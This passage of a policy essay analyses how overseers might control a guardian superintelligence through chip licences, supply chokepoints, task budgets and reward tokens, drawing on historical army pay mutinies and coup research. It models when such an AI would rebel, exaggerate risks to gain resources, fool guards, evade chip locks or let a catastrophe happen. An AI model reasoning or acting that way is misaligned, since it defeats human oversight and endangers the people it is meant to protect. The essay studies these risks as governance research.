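5. Each operation that the block controls uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

The random number is different each time, so the owner can't reuse an old licence. The allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip loses power.

Petrie calls this a deadman's switch, after the devices that stop a train if the driver lets go. He chose it because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is disconnected from the internet in an unknown place. Silence from the authoriser therefore has the same effect as a refusal. This resembles an expiring appropriation, but it is stronger in one respect, because the chip stops by itself and a general can't threaten it. When an army's money lapses, a finance clerk still has to refuse the general who wants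 to be paid.

A single switch would be an obvious target, so Petrie would scatter thousands of them across each chip. Each switch needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 switches would take up about 0.5 percent of an Nvidia H100, an AI chip with 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to disable most of the switches without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie's main aim is to stop a secret billion-dollar project from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. A more ambitious aim is to stop a state that possesses the chips, but he does not include a superintelligence in his list of attackers.

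A related proposal would control what a chip does as well as whether it runs. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), written partly by staff of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, sets out an early version. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives a fuller design, in which a second processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can inspect everything that passes between them. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both. If someone interferes with the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys, and it can also destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

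*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the second processor would need a reliable clock to enforce time limits, and that different parties could make the processor and the enclosure. Aarne and Petrie intend the scheme mainly for agreements between states that don't trust each other (*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, 2025). Overseers might use it to let a guardian monitor laboratories but not design weapons, much as an appropriation limits money to a stated purpose. They would first have to write rules precise enough for the processor to tell the two kinds of work apart.

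The main objection to licences is that a guardian able to design and make its own chips would leave the locks out. Even before it owned a factory, it could hide a weakness in the lock if people asked it to help design their next generation of chips. Petrie recommends auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of the finished chips to look for changes. These checks are sensible against human saboteurs, but the guardian would be a far better designer than the people auditing its work.

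### Location checks in 2026

Many of the parts for a chip licence already exist. According to CNAS, iPhones block unauthorised apps, Google remotely checks the chips in its data centres, and some companies sell hardware that needs an operating licence. But manufacturers don't usually design these features to resist a well-funded attacker who has the chip in a laboratory. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to strengthen them. Petrie's switch exists only as a design. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has opposed the idea, and its chief security officer wrote in August 2025 that its chips should not have kill switches.

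American legislators have proposed a milder measure, the Chip Security Act, which a House committee passed by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. It is meant to show whether exported chips have been diverted. It does not force companies to install location trackers or remote off-switches, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill would accept "periodic on-site audits" as a security mechanism. An owner who knew when the auditors were coming could move the chips beforehand.

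The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says the company's staff privately told him they could certainly do it (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its own tracking tool. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. In early December legislators were still trying to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill.

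In a January 2024 article, Tim Fist of the think tank CNAS compared controls built into chips with the seismometers that detect underground nuclear tests (CNAS (2024)). The comparison suits the 2026 measures well, because a tracker can locate a chip but can't turn it off, just as a seismometer can detect a test but can't prevent it. Tracking would still be useful groundwork for licences, because an authoriser has to know which chips exist and who owns them.

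### Control of new chips

Overseers might not need locks if they could decide who gets chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is easier to control than the other things AI needs. Outsiders can detect large AI systems because they run on thousands of specialised chips that draw a lot of electricity. Suppliers can withhold chips from a buyer, whereas software and data are easy to copy. Governments can count chips, and few companies make them.

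Some of those companies are *chokepoints*, which means they supply an input with so few producers that one of them can withhold it from everyone else. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's leading AI chips, including Nvidia's. Three companies, two of them South Korean, make nearly all the fast memory that these chips need. ASML's machines also need regular servicing. The Match Act, another American bill, would press allies to stop both selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China and maintaining it there, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

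China is the best available test of how well this control works. American restrictions have made advanced chips harder for Chinese companies to get, but some companies use smugglers, and others rent computing power from data centres abroad. China is also trying to develop its own chipmaking equipment. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine, though it had not yet produced a working chip. Emerson expected the weaker side to look for other sources like this, and a superintelligence would presumably find them sooner.

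Chip supply also limits the amount of work a guardian can do more than it limits the guardian's intelligence. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University, saw "substantial reason to think" that affordable hardware could already support superintelligent work at faster than human speed. If he was right, a guardian could keep thinking on a small number of chips that its overseers had overlooked, though it would need far more to watch every dangerous laboratory in the world.

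The rules for approving chip sales matter too. The US Commerce Department can currently allow or block an export without asking Congress. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) describes a bill that would let Congress stop a sale through a joint resolution. The president could veto the resolution, and since his own department would already have favoured the sale, Congress would usually need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. If Congress did nothing, the sale would go ahead. Overseers who wanted chip supplies to work like appropriations would have to reverse that default and require a recent vote in favour before each delivery to a guardian.

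### A ban on owning industry

Withholding chips achieves nothing if the guardian can make its own. Supply control therefore also requires a rule that the guardian may not own or run the industries it depends on, including chip factories, toolmakers, power stations and robot plants. The rule would have to cover indirect control too, because a guardian could buy a factory through a front company, or advise the human managers so well that they did whatever it suggested. Goertzel's Nanny might break such a rule from the start, because it would have "connectivity" to the world's robot factories.

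People could probably detect a serious breach early. An advanced chip factory costs billions of dollars and buys from hundreds of specialised suppliers, who would notice an unfamiliar customer. Inspectors could also follow Forethought's advice and judge each plant by what it could make, not by what its owners say it is for.

But somebody would then have to close the factory, and since the guardian would be the strongest force available, overseers would be asking it to enforce the ban against itself. Jiang Zemin got China's army out of business largely because its officers already obeyed the party. Overseers with that much authority over a guardian would hardly need the ban, and without it they would have to catch the breach while they could still switch off the guardian's licensed chips. The ban is therefore much more useful as an early warning than as a permanent barrier.

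### Tasks with a budget and a deadline

Drexler would avoid building a guardian with broad goals. He thinks people can get everything they want from advanced AI by using many separate services, each with a limited job. Services typically "deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times", which are much the same limits that an appropriation sets.

Drexler was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a wide range of goals would give an AI reason to gather resources and protect itself. In an early example from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, a machine whose goal is to play the best possible game of chess turns everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Drexler replies that the argument applies only to goals of indefinite scope and duration. A system that only has to translate one sentence has no use for a power station. Making the system more intelligent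 doesn't change this, because the extra resources would still be wasted on that sentence.

A mandate to prevent catastrophes has no natural end, however, so it would give an AI a reason to seek more resources. Overseers who followed Drexler would have to keep the mandate themselves and assign AI systems only parts of it. They might grant a system 1,000 chips for 30 days to check 40 laboratories for a particular virus. On day 31 the chips would go back to a common pool even if the system had checked only 35 laboratories, and it would need a new grant to check the other five.

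Monthly grants could become a formality, as Federal Farmer feared votes to fund the American army would. A committee that approved every request would in effect be running one permanent guardian. Drexler also concedes that human organisations using AI services might themselves pursue resources and power.

A deeper problem is that a task budget limits the guardian only while someone else controls the resources. If the guardian's robots guarded the data centre, the chips would return to the pool on day 31 only if the guardian allowed it. Drexler's partial answer is that no single system should be that dominant. He imagines many highly capable AI systems, including security services with "arbitrarily large advantages in resources" over any system that turned dangerous. He also argues that these systems would find it hard to conspire if they were numerous, had different information and objectives,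 and could expose each other's deceptions.

This is a reasonable argument against having a single guardian, but it doesn't help the overseers of one. If a guardian had no rivals, like Goertzel's Nanny, nobody else would be strong enough to take back what it had borrowed. And if the security services jointly controlled most of the world's force, people would need some way to control them as a group.

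### Rewards that only people can issue

Bostrom considered a form of pay for machines in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The philosopher John Danaher described the idea that year for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The designers would give an AI the goal of collecting reward tokens, which are secret numbers that mean nothing to anyone else. They would create the numbers before building the AI, lock them away, and hand them out one at a time for good behaviour. If the AI tried to take the tokens, guards would destroy them.

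Bostrom would make the AI so impatient that it would not risk its next token for a long-term plan. The first token gives it 99 percent of the utility it could ever have (utility measures how well its goals are met), and each later token gives it 99 percent of what remains. He assumes the AI always sees at least a 2 percent risk of losing the next token if it misbehaves, and less than a 1 percent risk if it cooperates.

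Simple arithmetic shows why these numbers work. Call the utility that remains 1, and suppose that an AI that loses its next token never gets another. If it cooperates, the next token alone is worth more than

$$0.99 \times 0.99 = 0.9801$$

If the AI misbehaves, it has at most a 98 percent chance of getting anything, so misbehaving is worth at most 0.98 even if it could then steal every other token. Cooperating is worth slightly more. The result could easily change with a more patient AI. If the next token provided only half of the remaining utility, the AI could count on just 0.495 from it by cooperating, and a plan to steal the whole stock might look much better.

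Like soldiers' pay, the tokens stop unless someone issues them. But soldiers who aren't paid eventually have to find food, while a guardian without tokens would still have working chips and robots. Withholding the tokens would therefore remove its reason to obey without weakening it. If the overseers destroyed the whole stock as a punishment, they would have nothing left to offer.

The tokens could also fail to control the guardian while the overseers still held them. Bostrom's 2 percent depends on the guards noticing a theft in time, and a superintelligence might correctly expect to fool them. The rewards could also stop mattering, because after three tokens the AI has all but a millionth of the utility that tokens can give it. If its designers had accidentally given it another goal worth even slightly more than that last millionth, it would give up all the remaining tokens for that goal.

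Bostrom himself worried that the AI might take dangerous precautions to protect its rewards, fearing that the people issuing them would make mistakes, fall ill or lose power to a new regime. People might also be unable to tell whether its work had really benefited them. This second problem is worse with a guardian, because when no disaster happens, the overseers can't easily tell whether the guardian prevented one or merely claimed to. Bostrom's last worry was that strange considerations could disturb the AI's reasoning, such as a suspicion that it was living in a simulation.

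### Setting limits early and dividing them among states

Most of these objections concern a guardian that already has its own factory or enough force to take what it wants. Proponents can reply that people should set the limits before then. Bostrom argues that controls must be in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it might be too strong to restrain. CNAS suggests building security features into the most powerful chips now and switching on the restrictions only when needed.

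There may not be much time. If companies had started work in December 2026, they would finish between the middle of 2028 and the end of 2030, according to CNAS's estimate. Chips sold before then would have no locks and would keep running for years.

Bostrom also recommends *tripwires*, which are tests that shut a project down if the AI gains certain abilities or tries to escape its confinement. Overseers could add one for any attempt to buy chipmaking tools. He warns that developers might get frustrated and weaken tripwires that kept interrupting their work. The American two-year limit on army money lost much of its force in a similar way, through a permissive legal opinion and then a four-year spending law. A superintelligence might be better at arguing for exemptions than the army was.

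The other part of the reply is to divide production among several states. The chip industry is already divided this way by accident, with leading companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. If each country kept its own part, a guardian that wanted independence would have to win over or replace several suppliers at once. CNAS sees the small number of countries as an advantage, because only a few would have to agree to put locks on every advanced chip. However, the small number also means that a guardian would have few governments to persuade.

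Governments are trying to undo this division. The United States and China both want to make more advanced chips at home, and each new American restriction gives China a stronger reason to do so. In July 2026, after legislators moved to put three chip measures into the defence bill, Beijing called the curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If a country built a complete chip industry, a guardian could take over the whole industry in one place.

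States could divide the licence keys more easily than the factories. Petrie suggests that several independent parties should have to cooperate to sign a licence. Suppose seven states each hold a share of the key and any five can sign. A guardian that had lost their trust would need to win back, deceive or coerce five of them to keep running, while any three could stop it by refusing to sign. If all seven had to sign, one state could stop the guardian alone, perhaps because it was planning an attack the guardian was there to prevent. Requiring only four signatures would make it harder for hostile states to stop the guardian, but easier for the guardian to get the signatures it needed.

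These arrangements could plausibly keep a young guardian dependent as long as no state or company could supply everything it needed. But they can't stop people who find the guardian useful from giving away their leverage. If it offered to run a chip factory at half the usual cost, or urgently needed one to deal with a real threat, the overseers might well vote for the exemption.

### The cost of asking first

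Any limit that makes a guardian wait for people can also delay its response to an emergency. Petrie's allowance counts operations, so a busy chip uses it up faster. An allowance that lasts seven days at a quarter of full speed would last less than two days in an emergency, when the guardian would need to run at full speed. A power cut would reset the allowance to zero, and the guardian would need new licences before its chips could restart. An attacker might therefore cut the power first and then target the people who sign the licences.

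Petrie's remedy is to make licences last for days and keep satellite links or couriers ready to deliver new ones if the usual connection fails. He would also keep backup copies of the keys in several places, because the chips would never run again if every copy were lost.

Drexler thinks people can keep the important decisions without slowing down the urgent ones. He separates tactical actions, such as launching a defensive missile, from strategic choices about what to defend and how. Machines can handle the tactics at their own speed under a plan that people have approved in advance. American nuclear strategy already works somewhat like this. Officials have revised it over decades, but it provides for a very fast counterstrike. In a crisis, a leader could also choose quickly from a short list of good options prepared by AI.

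Drexler expects events that demand a completely new strategy at superhuman speed to be rare. He is probably right, but a guardian against catastrophes exists largely to handle rare events. The guardian also needs the means to carry out any approved plan, and giving it those means weakens its overseers' control. Congress made a similar concession to the American military with the Feed and Forage Act.

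Reward tokens would not delay a guardian's response, since the overseers would give them after the work. But the impatience that makes the tokens effective would also discourage long-term preparation. An AI that gets 99 percent of its remaining utility from the next token has little reason to prepare for a pandemic ten years away, unless the overseers can recognise good preparation and reward it now.

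Chip supply is slower still. A new chip takes months to make, and a guardian facing a sudden threat could not wait for one. The overseers could let it keep spare chips and long licences for such a case. But reserves that let it protect people for ten days while the overseers were unreachable would also let it ignore the overseers for ten days.

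## Does withholding pay restrain soldiers or provoke them?

Soldiers whose pay stops can obey in the hope of getting it back, go home, or use their weapons to collect it. People who trust the power of the purse expect them to obey, whereas Machiavelli thought a hungry army would fight. There are many historical examples of unpaid armies, but most went unpaid because civilians were short of money, not because anyone meant to restrain them.

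### The army that purged Parliament

By early 1647 the New Model Army had won the civil war against Charles I for the English Parliament, and Parliament wanted to get rid of the army. It planned to send some regiments to Ireland and disband most of the remaining infantry. It owed the infantry about 18 weeks' pay and the cavalry about 43, but offered only six weeks' pay on disbandment, and later eight. When soldiers drew up a petition about their arrears, Parliament threatened to treat the petition's promoters as enemies of the state.

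The regiments elected representatives and refused to disband. In early June Parliament agreed to much of the pay, but in those same days a troop of cavalry seized the king from Parliament's custody. The army marched into London in August. In December 1648 soldiers under Colonel Thomas Pride stood at the entrance to the Commons, arrested about 45 members and turned away well over a hundred more.

Pay was only part of the reason for the purge. The day before, the Commons had voted to continue negotiating with the king, whom the officers wanted to put on trial. But the quarrel over arrears had led the soldiers to organise politically and given them a reason to see Parliament as their enemy. The members who remained set up the court that condemned the king, and then sold Crown lands to settle the arrears. By then, many private soldiers had sold their claims to their officers for a fraction of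 the value.

### Newburgh and Philadelphia, 1783

The American Congress of 1783 had even less money than Parliament, because it could not levy taxes and had to ask the states for funds. Robert Morris, who ran its finances, had stopped the army's regular pay in 1782 and promised to make it up after the war. Congress had also promised the officers half pay for life. As peace approached, officers camped near Newburgh, New York, feared that Congress would send them home without keeping either promise.

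In March 1783 an anonymous letter urged the officers to refuse to disband if peace came, and to abandon the country to the enemy if it didn't. George Washington called them together and appealed to their honour, and they voted to trust Congress. A week later Congress replaced the half pay with five years' full pay, paid in interest-bearing certificates because it had no cash.

Newburgh is evidence that soldiers' loyalty doesn't depend only on money. The officers had waited a long time for their pay and led the strongest force in the country, but they gave way to a general they admired. Their threat probably still helped them, since Congress made its concession within days of hearing about it.

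The enlisted men in Philadelphia that June were also owed back pay, and Washington was not there to dissuade them. About 400 of them surrounded the building where Congress met and demanded that their pay be settled before they were discharged. Pennsylvania's leaders declined to call out the militia because they doubted it would turn out to protect Congress, so Congress left for Princeton. The mutiny collapsed as loyal troops approached. Courts-martial sentenced two sergeants to death, but Congress pardoned them.

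### The Spanish army in Flanders

Mutiny became almost routine in the army that Spain sent to put down the Dutch revolt. The historian Geoffrey Parker counted at least 45 mutinies between 1572 and 1607 (cited in Kattenberg 2016, *Military Rebellion and Reason of State*). The Spanish treasury could never pay all 60,000 to 70,000 soldiers at once, so the companies competed for whatever money arrived.

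Around Christmas 1599, hungry soldiers waiting for winter quarters left their camp and occupied the village of Hamont. They elected a leader, as mutineers in this army usually did, and threatened the town of Mons with "total destruction" unless it paid them. Their general, Francisco de Mendoza, wanted to attack them but feared that any troops he sent would join the mutiny.

The authorities negotiated instead. In March 1600 they gave the mutineers, about 3,000 soldiers, the small town of Diest to live in and live off until their wages came. The mutineers took no orders from the high command, but they promised to defend the town against the Dutch. When a Dutch army invaded Flanders that summer, a general from the mutineers' own army humbly begged for their help, and some 2,000 of them agreed to fight at the battle of Nieuwpoort. Afterwards they went back to Diest and resumed their mutiny.

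The mutineers finally received 518,000 escudos in back pay. Including their upkeep, the mutiny cost about 16 percent of what Madrid sent the whole army in a year, although they made up only about 5 percent of its soldiers. Madrid's Council of State and War advised the king to pardon them all. A second group mutinied within months and demanded the same terms, and by August 1600 it had a town of its own.

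Some mutinies did far more harm to other people. In 1576 soldiers who had gone unpaid for years seized the town of Aalst, and that November Spanish troops sacked Antwerp. Parker estimated that about 8,000 people died there, while more recent historians estimate about 2,500. The violence drove provinces that had stayed loyal to Spain into an alliance with the rebels.

### Arrears and threats

In all these cases the soldiers had already done the work. To have leverage, a legislature has to pay soldiers if they obey and withhold pay if they don't. If it refuses to pay for past service, obedient soldiers lose their money too, and they then have little reason to think that further obedience will be rewarded.

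A late payment does much less harm if soldiers are confident that it will come. In January 2019 more than 40,000 members of the US Coast Guard missed a pay cheque during a government shutdown. They stayed at their posts, and Congress paid them afterwards. Historians write more about mutinies than about unpaid armies that complained but kept serving, so a list of famous cases exaggerates the danger of withholding pay.

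Timing probably mattered as well. Parliament and Congress both tried to dismiss their soldiers cheaply when the fighting was over or nearly so. The fourth condition for leverage, that civilians can bear to withhold money, is easiest to meet at that point. But soldiers know this too, and may press their claims while they still have weapons.

### Military budgets and coups

Researchers can count many more cases by studying coups. McMahon and Slantchev cite an estimate that coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. If withholding money provokes soldiers, coups should be more common where governments spend little on their armies.

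In a 2014 article using data on 153 countries from 1963 to 1999, the economist Gabriel Leon found that coups were more likely when a country's military spending, as a share of its economy, was lower than usual for that country. According to Econlib (2016), an increase in spending of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) was associated with a fall in the chance of a coup over the following years from 18 percent to 8 percent.

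Causation could also run the other way, because a coup may change the budget. To address this, Leon compared successful coups with failed ones. Success depends partly on luck, so countries where coups failed give some idea of what would have happened without a takeover in the countries where they succeeded. Military spending rose by roughly one percentage point of GDP more after successful coups than after failed ones. This is fairly good evidence that soldiers who take power pay themselves more.

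The evidence that low spending causes coups is weaker. Leon compared each country with its own average, which removed lasting differences such as geography, and related spending to coups in later years. But a government that is losing control may both cut its army's budget and become more vulnerable to a coup, without the cut causing the coup. A government that fears a coup may also raise military spending beforehand, which would make spending look less effective at preventing coups than it is.

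Econlib applied the finding to the failed Turkish coup of July 2016, which followed a sharp fall in military spending as a share of the economy. That is a single case, and a reader pointed out that the plotters were a faction of the army, not its leadership. The reader also mentioned 1997, when Turkish generals forced out a government while spending on the war against Kurdish insurgents was high.

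In *Coups d'état and Defense Spending*, Bove and Nisticò (2014) examined 40 coups one at a time, 20 successful and 20 failed. They compared each country's military spending with a weighted average of spending in countries that had no coup. To study Chile after 1973, for example, they would choose weights so that the average closely matched Chile's military spending before General Augusto Pinochet seized power. Any later gap between Chile's spending and that average would be their estimate of the coup's effect.

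Successful coups generally led to large increases in military spending. The exceptions were often coups that led to democracy, as in Portugal after 1974. Failed coups mostly raised spending too, though by less, possibly because frightened governments tried to buy off the army. If so, even a failed coup that ruins the plotters can benefit soldiers who took no part in it. These findings don't measure what happens when civilians withhold money, but they suggest that coups offer a financial reward.

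Who gets the money may matter more than the total. Bove and Nisticò warn that a bigger budget may not placate junior officers and ordinary soldiers if it goes to senior officers from a different ethnic group, and they give Nigeria in 1966 and Liberia in 1980 as examples of that divide. In *Military spending as a coup-proofing strategy*, a study of Spain between 1850 and 1915, Sabaté Domingo, Espuelas and Herranz-Loncán (2017) consider the recent research on total spending inconclusive and argue that the total can hide changes in what governments spend the money on. For example, a minister could cut soldiers' wages to buy guns without changing the total.

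Funding an army well gives it less reason to rebel, but can also make it more dangerous. *Soldiers or Politicians?* (Leon, 2014) presents a model in which higher military spending in a country with weak institutions makes the country more likely to win a war, but also makes a coup more likely to succeed.

### The loyalty inequality

A simple inequality captures both effects. Let $W$ be the value that soldiers place on their future pay, allowing for the chance that it never arrives. Let $p$ be the chance that a coup succeeds and $V$ the value of its prize. If soldiers care only about these things, they stay loyal when

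$$W > pV$$

Suppose the government promises soldiers pay worth 40, while a coup has a 30 percent chance of success and would bring them 100 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. Soldiers who fully trust the promise compare 40 with an expected 30 from a coup and stay loyal. If they think there is only a 60 percent chance that the government will keep its word, the promise is worth 24 to them, the same as if their pay had been cut by 40 percent, and they rebel.

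A cut-off changes both sides of the inequality, but at different speeds. $W$ falls as soon as soldiers conclude that the money has gone for good. The chance of success, $p$, falls only when they run short of food and fuel or start to desert. The army is therefore most dangerous just after the cut. An army that owns companies keeps part of its income, so it has less reason to rebel at that point, but also less reason to give in.

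The inequality leaves out punishment for a failed coup, which would make soldiers more cautious. It also leaves out loyalty that doesn't depend on gain, so it would have predicted more trouble at Newburgh than Washington faced.

### Why soldiers doubt promises of pay

A government that can't afford high wages today could promise them for later. Besley and Robinson (2010), in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, study governments that know a strong army may turn on them. As McMahon and Slantchev summarise the argument, a society bitterly divided over public spending may be unable to commit to the wages that would keep a full-sized army loyal. The ruler's best choice is then to keep the army small, which avoids a coup but leaves the country more weakly defended.

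McMahon and Slantchev object that coups never happen in this theory, because rulers always shrink the army in time. The theory therefore explains why some countries have weak armies better than it explains why others have coups.

Another reason for doubt is that the government may stop needing its soldiers. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni describe an army that an autocracy pays well to repress its opponents. A new democracy would not need that service and couldn't credibly promise to keep paying for it, so the army has a reason to prevent democracy. McMahon and Slantchev doubt this argument too, because nobody can disband an army overnight, and a government that still fears a coup has good reason to keep paying. Their reply is weaker once an army has started to disband. The officers at Newburgh understood that each regiment that went home would reduce their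 power to collect their pay.

### How an enemy can keep an army loyal

McMahon and Slantchev argue that a foreign threat can make coups less likely if the ruler understands the threat. A general who seizes power must defeat the ruler and then the foreign enemy, so a strong enemy makes power less worth seizing. The usual view is that foreign threats make coups more likely, because rulers respond by strengthening the army.

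In their model the general's chance of winning any fight depends on how strong his army is compared with his opponent. Ruling is worth 1 to him, and death or prison is worth 0. Suppose he values his present position at 0.3, and a coup costs him 0.2 whether or not it succeeds. His army has a strength of 4 and the ruler's guards have a strength of 1, so a coup has a $4/(4+1)$, or 80 percent, chance of success. With these invented numbers, his choice depends on the enemy:

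| | Enemy of strength 1 | Enemy of strength 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that he defeats the enemy | 80% | 25% |
| Expected value of staying loyal | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 |
| Expected value of a coup | 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.44 | 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 = 0 |
| Best choice | Coup | Loyalty |

A general who would overthrow a safe government would use the same army to defend it if a strong enemy threatened it. The enemy makes both choices less valuable to the general, but it reduces the value of a coup more, while the downsides of a coup stay the same.

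McMahon and Slantchev show that a ruler who knows the size of the threat can always find a mix of rewards and limits that keeps the army loyal, though this sometimes makes the army less effective. The ruler is in danger when the army knows more about the threat than she does. If she expects a large threat, she gives the army more resources, which it can use against her if the threat turns out to be small. If she expects a small threat, the army stays loyal but may be too weak to protect her.

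The historical cases loosely fit this model. The New Model Army turned on Parliament after beating the king, whereas the mutineers of Diest, with a Dutch army nearby, went out to fight for the government that owed them money. But those mutineers wanted back pay and showed no sign of wanting to govern, so their case only partly tests the model.

### Standing aside

Soldiers can also bring down a government by not defending it. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly for this reason and less because of coups. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so it has little reason to save the dictator from a popular uprising. Egypt's generals let protesters force out President Hosni Mubarak in February 2011, and the army kept its companies and its American aid.

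Paine concludes that an outside threat makes a competent army loyal only if the threat would destroy the whole elite, including the army's leaders. This narrows McMahon and Slantchev's result, because in their model an officer who fails to defeat the enemy loses everything and so always has a reason to fight. If he could keep his post under the winner, a stronger enemy might only give him a reason to stay in barracks.

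Withholding pay gives soldiers more reason to stand aside when the government is threatened, because unpaid soldiers lose less if it falls. Standing aside is also much less risky than a coup, since soldiers don't have to seize a palace or agree on a new ruler, and they can blame their inaction on a lack of supplies. A legislature that cuts off its army may therefore avoid a coup but be left undefended.

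### A guardian that wants no pay

Most of the terms that restrain soldiers in these models would disappear for a guardian superintelligence. If it wants no pay, $W$ is zero, unless its designers give it an artificial wage such as Bostrom's reward tokens. If it is nearly certain to win, $p$ is close to 1. The inequality then becomes

$$0 > V$$

On these terms the guardian stays loyal only if it would rather not take power.

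The guardian also lacks the restraint that comes from a foreign enemy, since it has no equal to fear after a coup. A second guardian of similar strength might restore that restraint, but a guardian that expected to survive a coup could stand aside while the other overthrew the overseers.

Unequal knowledge would be a much worse problem than it is with an army. Overseers would rely on the guardian to tell them which catastrophes were likely, then use its answers to decide how much equipment to give it. A guardian that wanted more equipment could exaggerate the risks, and the overseers would have few ways to check.

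The remaining factor is the value the guardian places on doing its job under human direction. McMahon and Slantchev mention a general who would not want a coup even if he were certain to win, and who therefore stays loyal however strong he is. They exclude him by assuming that every general wants to rule, but a guardian's designers would be trying to build something like him.

A strong desire to prevent catastrophes would not be enough to keep a guardian superintelligence from rebelling. Suppose it cares about nothing else, and expects to prevent 90 of the next 100 catastrophes under overseers who sometimes delay or overrule it, and 99 if it takes control. If it tries to take control and fails, the overseers switch it off and it prevents none. It will then rebel once its chance of success exceeds 90/99, or about 91 percent. This example adds a number to Yudkowsky's argument from 2000 that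 a well-meaning AI would remove human interference.

The overseers' threats could raise or lower that risk. If the guardian believes they will cut its supplies only when it disobeys, it still expects to prevent 90 catastrophes by obeying, and the threshold for rebelling stays at 91 percent. But if it comes to believe they will cut its supplies whatever it does, it expects to prevent only 60 by obeying, and the threshold falls to 60/99, or about 61 percent. The unpaid soldiers of 1647 had a similar reason to stop obeying, although they wanted their wages and the guardian in this example wants to protect people.

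Designers could reduce the danger by making the guardian value its overseers' authority for its own sake. In the example, the guardian would stay loyal even if it were certain to win, as long as it valued that authority more than preventing the nine extra catastrophes it could prevent alone. If it expected its supplies to be cut off, it would have to value the authority more than preventing 39. Overseers who want to use supplies as leverage therefore need to convince the guardian that obedience will keep the supplies coming, while a rebellion would still probably fail.

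The guardian could also choose not to stop a catastrophe. A pandemic could kill its overseers without harming any machines, so it is not the kind of shared threat that Paine thinks makes a competent army loyal. A guardian that valued preventing catastrophes would act anyway, because letting people die would defeat its purpose. Its mandate therefore protects people much better against neglect than against a coup. A guardian that only pretended to value its mandate might let the pandemic happen, and it could plausibly blame a lack of supplies if the overseers had recently cut them.

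## How soon could AI-run industry do without people?

Overseers can threaten a guardian's supplies only while people still provide some of them. Forecasts of how long that will last differ by decades, partly because forecasters disagree about robots and partly because they mean different things by "doing without people".

The strictest version is self-sufficient AI, which would need no human work at all. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, an essay for Planned Obsolescence, lists what this would take. Robots would have to repair the power stations and the buildings that house the chips. To grow, they would also have to mine high-purity quartz, make it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power sources to run them. Knowing how to do all this would not be enough, because if everyone died while people were still running the power stations, even an AI that understood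 the stations might not get robots to them in time.

### Three grades of automation

A later essay in Planned Obsolescence measures automation by how much an industry would produce if everyone stopped working in it. Even today, farming would produce nothing, because tractors and harvesters would sit idle. Cotra names three points that an industry could pass on its way to full automation.

| Grade | What it means | What a strike by people would do |
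|---|---|---|
| None yet | Machines produce nothing without people | Stop production |
| Adequacy | Machines can just barely produce something alone | Cut production drastically |
| Parity | Losing the AIs would hurt output more than losing the people | Slow production, perhaps a lot |
| Supremacy | Output would rise if the people left | Raise production |

People keep most of their leverage until AI-run industry can produce enough to survive without them, and it may be able to produce something alone well before then. Suppose a guardian has 10,000 robots that last five years each, so it needs about 170 new ones a month to replace those that wear out. If a strike cut production from 1,000 robots a month to 50, the guardian's force would slowly shrink towards 3,000, the number that 50 a month can maintain.

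At parity, people depend on the AIs' work more than the AIs depend on theirs. In Emerson's terms, the power advantage shifts to the AIs at roughly this point, at least in production. A strike could still do damage, but the guardian might accept it. Cotra has described AI research as fully automated once dismissing all human staff would slow progress by less than 25 percent. A guardian whose industry had reached that level might accept a 25 percent slowdown to get rid of its overseers.

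AI has already reached supremacy in chess, where a human partner can only slow a computer down. If the same were true of workers in industry, overseers who withdrew them would be helping a guardian. Cotra thinks that by then every country would rely entirely on automated armed forces, and that AI could easily take over if it tried.

She applies the grades separately to AI research and AI production, which covers everything from chip factories to power stations. She expects research to reach each grade first. A guardian could therefore be designing its own successors while people still supplied its electricity.

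### Cotra's forecast and Lee's

In January 2026 Cotra thought self-sufficient AI was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. She may expect it sooner than that suggests. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives her median date for parity in AI production as mid-2032. The essay's own median for a similar milestone, which also covers fighting wars, is late 2034, though its author says his views had shifted moderately in the previous week.

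Cotra and Lee debate the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Timothy Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

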